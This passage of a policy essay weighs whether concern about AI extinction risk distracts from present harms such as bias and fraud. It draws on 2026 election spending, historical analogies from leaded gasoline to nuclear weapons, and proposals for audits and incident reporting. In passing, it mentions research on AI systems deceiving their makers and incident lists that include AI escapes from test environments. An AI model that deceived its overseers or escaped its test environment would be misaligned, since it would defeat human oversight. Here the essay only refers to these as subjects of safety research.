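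Political donations fit poorly with the plot theory, in which OpenAI's leaders spread fear to win strict rules that would shut out competitors. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants a single federal law to override state rules and argues that regulation protects established companies. The donation is easier to reconcile with Gebru's charge that executives want to police themselves.

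### Laws and the 2026 campaigns

Legislatures have acted on both present harms and catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some current uses, such as certain forms of social scoring, and requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess large-scale dangers. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes without the subject's consent. That fall, California required leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and about two weeks later it set rules for companion chatbots. Nobody knows whether these governments would have done more about present harms if they had ignored catastrophic risks.

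In the November 2026 elections, two months after Coxon's resignation, voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). This suggests that fear of extinction does not easily displace concern about AI's more immediate effects.

Hashim judged that AI did not decide most votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, however, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both can be true if many of those voters would have chosen the same candidate anyway.

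Gage divides the people trying to influence AI policy into six factions, including AI safety, AI ethics and AI populists. Political committees from the safety and populist factions together spent $44.4 million, while the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. The ethics faction was not among the big spenders, but this doesn't show that the others drew money away from it. Many research and advocacy groups are charities, which American law bars from campaigning for candidates.

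Before the vote, the industry's committees were already changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI committees supported lost. All 11 candidates whom the populist committees opposed also lost. But Democrats did so well nationally that the results are weak evidence of what the spending achieved.

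Gage counts 41 local measures on data centers, and voters went against the industry in 40 of them. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary construction bans could affect about 45% of planned US data center capacity. These voters may be thinking about their electricity bills, but a shortage of computing power could also slow the development of the systems that safety researchers fear. A campaign about present harms might therefore delay advanced AI more than one about extinction, unless companies build elsewhere.

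Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. The new Congress will therefore be a better test of crowding out than the election was, because a committee writing a bill must choose which subjects to leave out.

### What nobody has measured

The questions Buolamwini raised about money and legislative attention have been studied the least. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave well-documented harms in a "visibility gap." Supporting such an argument requires evidence from inside institutions.

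Grunewald's list of grants shows what several organizations received, but not which proposals foundations turned down or whether program officers moved money from one kind of AI risk to the other. Alexander's claim that the two causes have separate donors was reasonable in 2021, but governments and AI companies have since become important sources of money too. Researchers could compare how spending on present harms changed among donors who took up existential risk after 2023 and among similar donors who did not.

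Talent may be the scarcest resource. A graduate student who chooses to study how AI systems might deceive their makers is not available to study biased hiring software. But the same student might otherwise have gone into finance or physics, in which case research on present harms has lost no one. Roytburg and Miller's counts of published papers show that the two fields are about the same size, but not what researchers in one would be doing if the other did not exist. Interviews with people who changed fields would help, as would records of the jobs and doctoral programs they turned down.

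Legislative time should be the easiest to measure, because committees publish their calendars and transcripts. A researcher could classify each hour of AI hearings by subject, then compare the months before and after both the extinction statement of May 2023 and Coxon's resignation in September 2026. If hours on bias and fraud fell while hours on catastrophe rose, that would be much better evidence of crowding out than the critics have produced so far.

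## How closely the earlier cases resemble AI

Without such records, people in the AI dispute often argue from the history of other technologies. They pick different histories and sometimes draw opposite lessons from them.

### What writers on AI take from history

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks have come from people who control a technology and use it to gain wealth and power, rather than from the technology itself. They thought the executives who had signed the extinction statement were best placed to do this with AI, and that the rules those executives proposed would strengthen their control over it. They also expected people to do harm with AI's help long before AI could do the same harm alone.

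This argument fits leaded gasoline well, since the companies that sold the additive also paid for most of the research on its safety. It fits nuclear weapons only partly, because two governments that did not want a war came close to one in 1962. CFCs are a counterexample, because the people who introduced them had no way to detect the danger.

In Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), Andrew Miller calls nuclear fission a boringly obvious comparison for AI and offers three others. The first is mustard gas, which injured a chemist in a Berlin laboratory in 1913, was used by armies in 1917, and was the subject of a ban agreed by governments in 1925. An AI system that is useful only as a weapon might need a similar treaty. The second is dynamite, a construction tool that the Prussian army used against French fortifications within three years of its patent.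 Miller's lesson is to make AI tools widely available, especially to people who defend against attacks. The third is leaded gasoline, which did its job but caused wider harm. Amazon's experimental résumé-screening software was similar, because it learned from ten years of mostly male applicants to mark women down. Miller's remedy for such products is to listen to critics early, as companies failed to do with Alice Hamilton.

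These comparisons help only once people agree on which kind of AI they are dealing with, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about that. The mustard gas example is also less encouraging than it looks, because the 1925 treaty banned using chemical weapons but not making them, and Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia ten years later.

In a 2025 book that predicts human extinction from AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite leaded gasoline and the Chernobyl nuclear accident as catastrophic risks that people ignored. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, responds with failed predictions of catastrophe, from Thomas Malthus's warnings about population to the Y2K computer bug. Y2K is a doubtful example because programmers spent years repairing software beforehand. Both lists would be easy to lengthen, so neither is much evidence of how often such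 warnings come true.

Defenders of work on existential risk sometimes point out that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. Erich Grunewald suspected that this complaint is rare mainly because few environmentalists who care about present damage doubt the more speculative dangers, whereas many people who care about AI's present harms do.

Grunewald also thought it might be reasonable to complain that climate change had distracted from air pollution. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and much of it comes from the same fuels that warm the planet. Campaigners could have promised people cleaner air in their own cities instead of a benefit shared with the whole world. But Santosh Harish, an air pollution specialist, didn't think climate change had been a distraction, because rich countries took it up after they had reduced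 air pollution and poor countries never stopped paying attention to their air. Deaths from air pollution have also fallen as a share of all deaths, though Grunewald noted that they might have fallen faster without the climate campaign.

### How low a probability should prompt action?

The philosopher Huw Price draws a lesson from disasters rather than campaigns. In *Big bang, low bar*, he argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. A simple version of the rule, for a precaution that works completely, is:

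lowest probability that justifies a precaution = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million. If it would prevent a $10 million accident, it is worth buying when the chance of the accident is above 10%. If the accident would cost $10 billion, a chance above 1 in 10,000 is enough.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold could stop rubber seals in the booster rockets from working, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management had put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated about 1 in 100. The shuttle program eventually lost two spacecraft in 135 flights, a rate far closer to the engineers' estimate.

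Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough standard for AI that might threaten the whole species. Airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats this rate as an upper limit on acceptable risk. He therefore thinks anyone who wants to disregard the danger needs exceptionally strong evidence.

Price responds to the objection that someone could stop almost any project by imagining a large enough disaster. He says people should rely on experts to judge which warnings are credible, and that many AI experts give probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. This is a good reason not to ignore existential risk, but it is less help in deciding how to divide attention. Price recommends that one community work on both kinds of risk, partly because early decisions about a technology limit later ones.

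The rule also depends on the cost of the precaution. Spending $1 billion to prevent a $10 billion accident would again be worthwhile only if the accident had at least a 10% chance of happening. A low probability can therefore justify investigating a danger, even if an expensive or harmful response would require a much higher one.

### How comparisons mislead

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied how American officials used history when they decided to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. He found that historical comparisons help people define a situation, see what is at stake and think of a response. They also help people judge whether that response would succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

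Many of President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea. This made the war look like an invasion from the north that American troops could stop, and made the advisers wary of provoking China. George Ball, a senior State Department official, instead compared the war with France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but failed to persuade them. Khong concluded that policymakers tend to choose comparisons based on superficial similarities and keep them despite contrary evidence.

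A comparison with leaded gasoline can do all six tasks for AI. It suggests that companies are hiding a known harm, that children will suffer, and that strict rules are right and will work. It also suggests that substitutes can cause harm, as MTBE did when it replaced lead and contaminated wells. Someone who starts with this comparison may never ask whether AI companies know as much about their products' dangers as Ethyl did about lead.

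LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 comparisons for AI. They describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (autocomplete), how it relates to people, how it is used or what side effects it has. Maas warns that choosing one comparison hides the others, and that a comparison can miss an important trait of AI or suggest one it doesn't have. He recommends asking what else people could have compared AI with, and what each comparison leaves out.

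The effect may be modest. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read a description of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus." Those who read the "beast" version were more likely to recommend tougher policing, but most people in both groups recommended it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear materials under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which is a warning to anyone who designs an AI treaty around one country's lead. The 43 works deal with early attempts at control, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz has no category for competition for attention between nuclear risks, so these works are of little help in judging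 whether attention to one risk harms work on others.

### The cases on five features

Five features should affect whether work on one risk helps or hurts work on another. Campaigners have less reason to quarrel if they accept that both risks are real. If the risks share a cause, research on one is useful for the other, and if they share a remedy, one law can reduce both. People who work on both risks can use skills and contacts from one in the other. Finally, people can use measurements to settle disputes that they can't settle with forecasts.

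| Case and pair of risks | Do both camps accept both risks? | Shared cause? | Shared remedy? | Same campaigners? | Measured or forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: war and fallout | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | War forecast; exposure to fallout measured |
| Cars: crashes and smog | Yes | Partly | Mostly not | Some | Both measured |
| Leaded gasoline: lead and smog | Not at first | Partly | Yes, by luck | Some | Smog measured; harm from low levels of lead forecast until the 1970s |
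| CFCs: ozone loss and warming | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Some | Both forecast, then measured |
| AI: existential risk and present harms | No | Disputed | For some policies | Few | Existential risk forecast; present harms documented but seldom counted |

The first column covers people who worked on either risk, because the companies and agencies responsible often denied both. Lead is an awkward case because General Motors supported unleaded gasoline to protect its catalytic converters, and didn't have to believe that lead in exhaust harmed children. A shared remedy can therefore work without its supporters agreeing about the risks.

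Most people who worry that AI could cause extinction accept that biased decisions and fraud happen but consider them less important, while many of their critics doubt that the risk of extinction is real or that anyone can estimate it. Campaigners in the four earlier pairs did not disagree in quite this lopsided way, though public health experts who wanted to concentrate on lead paint came close.

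Several pairs of risks share only part of their cause. The same car can have a rigid steering column and a dirty exhaust, but fixing one doesn't fix the other. CFCs both destroy ozone and trap heat, but carbon dioxide causes most of the warming.

AI's harms are similarly mixed. Amazon's résumé software was built to meet a goal its makers had set, but it produced biased results they did not want. Safety researchers fear the same kind of failure, on a larger scale, from more capable systems. A fraudster's deepfake program, by contrast, does what its user wants. Better control over AI's goals might help with biased hiring but would do little to stop deliberate fraud.

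For nuclear weapons, the two aims only partly shared a remedy. Campaigners wanted a complete test ban, which would have served both aims, but the treaty they got served mainly one.

How many people work on both AI risks depends on how one counts them. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers as mixed. But they sorted papers by keywords, so a researcher could qualify with one paper that used terms from both fields. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a single group rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. These figures cover researchers rather than campaigners, but they suggest that fewer people link the two AI fields than linked the campaigns against fallout and nuclear war.

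Of the earlier cases, nuclear weapons most resemble AI in the kind of danger, because each involves a forecast catastrophe and a harm already under way. But thousands of people marched against both nuclear dangers at once, which makes the politics quite different from the politics of AI.

### A policy that may serve both camps

Audits would let independent experts test AI systems and check a company's safety claims. Incident reporting rules would require companies to tell a public body when a system causes harm or nearly does, much as airlines and nuclear plants do.

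Both ideas have support from people who disagree about much else. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, was written jointly by two groups with rival forecasts. The first group thinks AI will probably surpass people at nearly everything within about a decade, while the second, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects slower change, like that brought by electricity. Both groups endorsed independent audits, published safety reports, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and quick public access to information about safety incidents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise found that papers on safety and on ethics share concerns about transparency, inadequate governance and whether other researchers can reproduce results.

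The agreement is narrower than it first appears. The joint statement asks auditors to evaluate systems during and at the end of training. That is the right time to look for dangerous abilities, but discrimination may show up only when an employer uses a system on its own applicants. A law that covered only training could satisfy the safety camp but do little for the ethics camp. An agency with 20 examiners would also have to divide them between studying hiring software and studying whether AI can help people with biological weapons.

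Earlier reviews failed because of who controlled them or what they left out. Ethyl had the power to approve the Bureau of Mines' findings on leaded gasoline, and EPA did not consider groundwater when it approved MTBE. Official reviews like these can reassure people about a danger that nobody has properly examined.

To avoid these problems, some of the work Hatz reviews proposes that private auditors check companies' management and security under public supervision, while public bodies run the most important safety tests themselves. Another proposal would have developers decide in advance which events they must report. If that list included wrongful denials of benefits as well as escapes from a test environment, incident reports could be useful to both camps even if they disagreed about which danger is greater.

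Critics may still worry that large companies can absorb the cost of audits more easily than small ones, or that they will weaken the agency in charge. In 2023, Meredith Whittaker raised the second objection to the regulator Sam Altman proposed. These are good reasons to exempt small developers and to pay auditors from public funds or a common fee, but weaker reasons to let companies assess themselves.

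### A policy on which remedies may conflict

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them.

People who fear catastrophe therefore often want to restrict the release of the most capable models. Hatz describes a 2025 strategy by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that would keep dangerous AI from hostile groups by protecting model weights and controlling advanced chips, much as governments guard nuclear material. Unlike uranium, a published model can be copied for free, so a single release could undermine years of control over chips. Nuclear history has no direct parallel to this.

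Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), by contrast, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that trying to keep AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile, since many people would depend on a small number of systems with the same flaws. They would rather strengthen defenses against attackers. Open models also let outside researchers look for bias without a company's permission. If concentrated power is the main danger, as Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued, restrictions could increase that danger while reducing a smaller one.

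Someone in either AI safety or AI ethics could take either side of this dispute. A person concerned only with present harms could favor limits because people use open image models to make fake intimate pictures, while a person who fears existential risk could oppose limits because a government or company with sole control of very powerful AI might permanently take away everyone else's freedom. Price's rule cannot settle the dispute when both the danger and the remedy could lead to catastrophe.

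Miller uses historical examples to support both restriction and wide access. Mustard gas is his example for restriction. Dynamite is his example for wide access, because France's slow licensing of explosives kept its army from responding to the Prussians with explosives of its own in the war of 1870. LawAI describes a similar disagreement between people who see AI as an open science and people who compare it with computer security. Publishing a software flaw has usually helped defenders, because programmers can fix it. But if an AI model writes persuasive scams, the weakness is in human judgment, which a software update can't fix.

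Regulators eased the conflict between mileage and safety by tying each car's fuel economy target to its size. Lawmakers could similarly reduce the conflict in AI by restricting only models that fail tests for specific dangers, such as helping to design a pathogen, and leaving the rest open. The comparison has a serious weakness, because a car's size is easy to measure, while tests may miss what a model can do. Users can also add abilities to a model after its release. Even with cars, manufacturers got around the size-based rules by selling more vehicles that counted as trucks.

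### Four remembered, mostly American campaigns

The four earlier campaigns are well known partly because they achieved something. Suppose that 40 campaigns competed with or followed another, and that 20 lost attention as a result while 20 got help. If historians remember one in ten of those that lost attention and half of those that got help, they will know of two that were harmed and ten that were helped. Help will then seem five times as common as harm, although the two were equally common.

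The record is also mostly American, so something peculiar to American politics can look like a general rule. In the United States, smog control took most of the lead out of gasoline. West Germany cut its limit on lead in gasoline to 0.15 grams per liter in 1976 to protect health, years before most of its cars had catalytic converters. The European Environment Agency reports that children's blood lead fell quickly once countries removed lead from gasoline. Countries could therefore get rid of lead without relying on smog control.

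Comparisons between countries help a little in judging what would otherwise have happened, but no country faced nuclear weapons without the Cold War. Hatz reports that researchers who study nuclear history for lessons about AI acknowledge the same difficulty, since they have a single case, an incomplete record and no way to observe the alternative. She adds that AI may change so quickly that the most relevant comparison is out of date before anyone finishes studying it.

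AI may also be too strange for such comparisons. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is much harder to understand than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their own view will have failed if AI can do virtually everything people do within the next decade. AI's strangeness matters less for the distraction claim than for forecasts of AI's effects, because the claim is about newspapers, legislatures and donors, which have changed less than the technology. But speed could still matter, because the campaign against lead benefited from smog control only after nearly fifty years, and people harmed by AI may not be able to wait that long for help from another cause.

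People who choose the cases usually have a side already, so those who want strict rules think of leaded gasoline and those who distrust dire warnings think of Y2K. A fairer test would start with a list made for another purpose, such as every technological hazard that Congress held hearings on in 1955 or 1975, and trace what happened with each one, including those now mostly forgotten.
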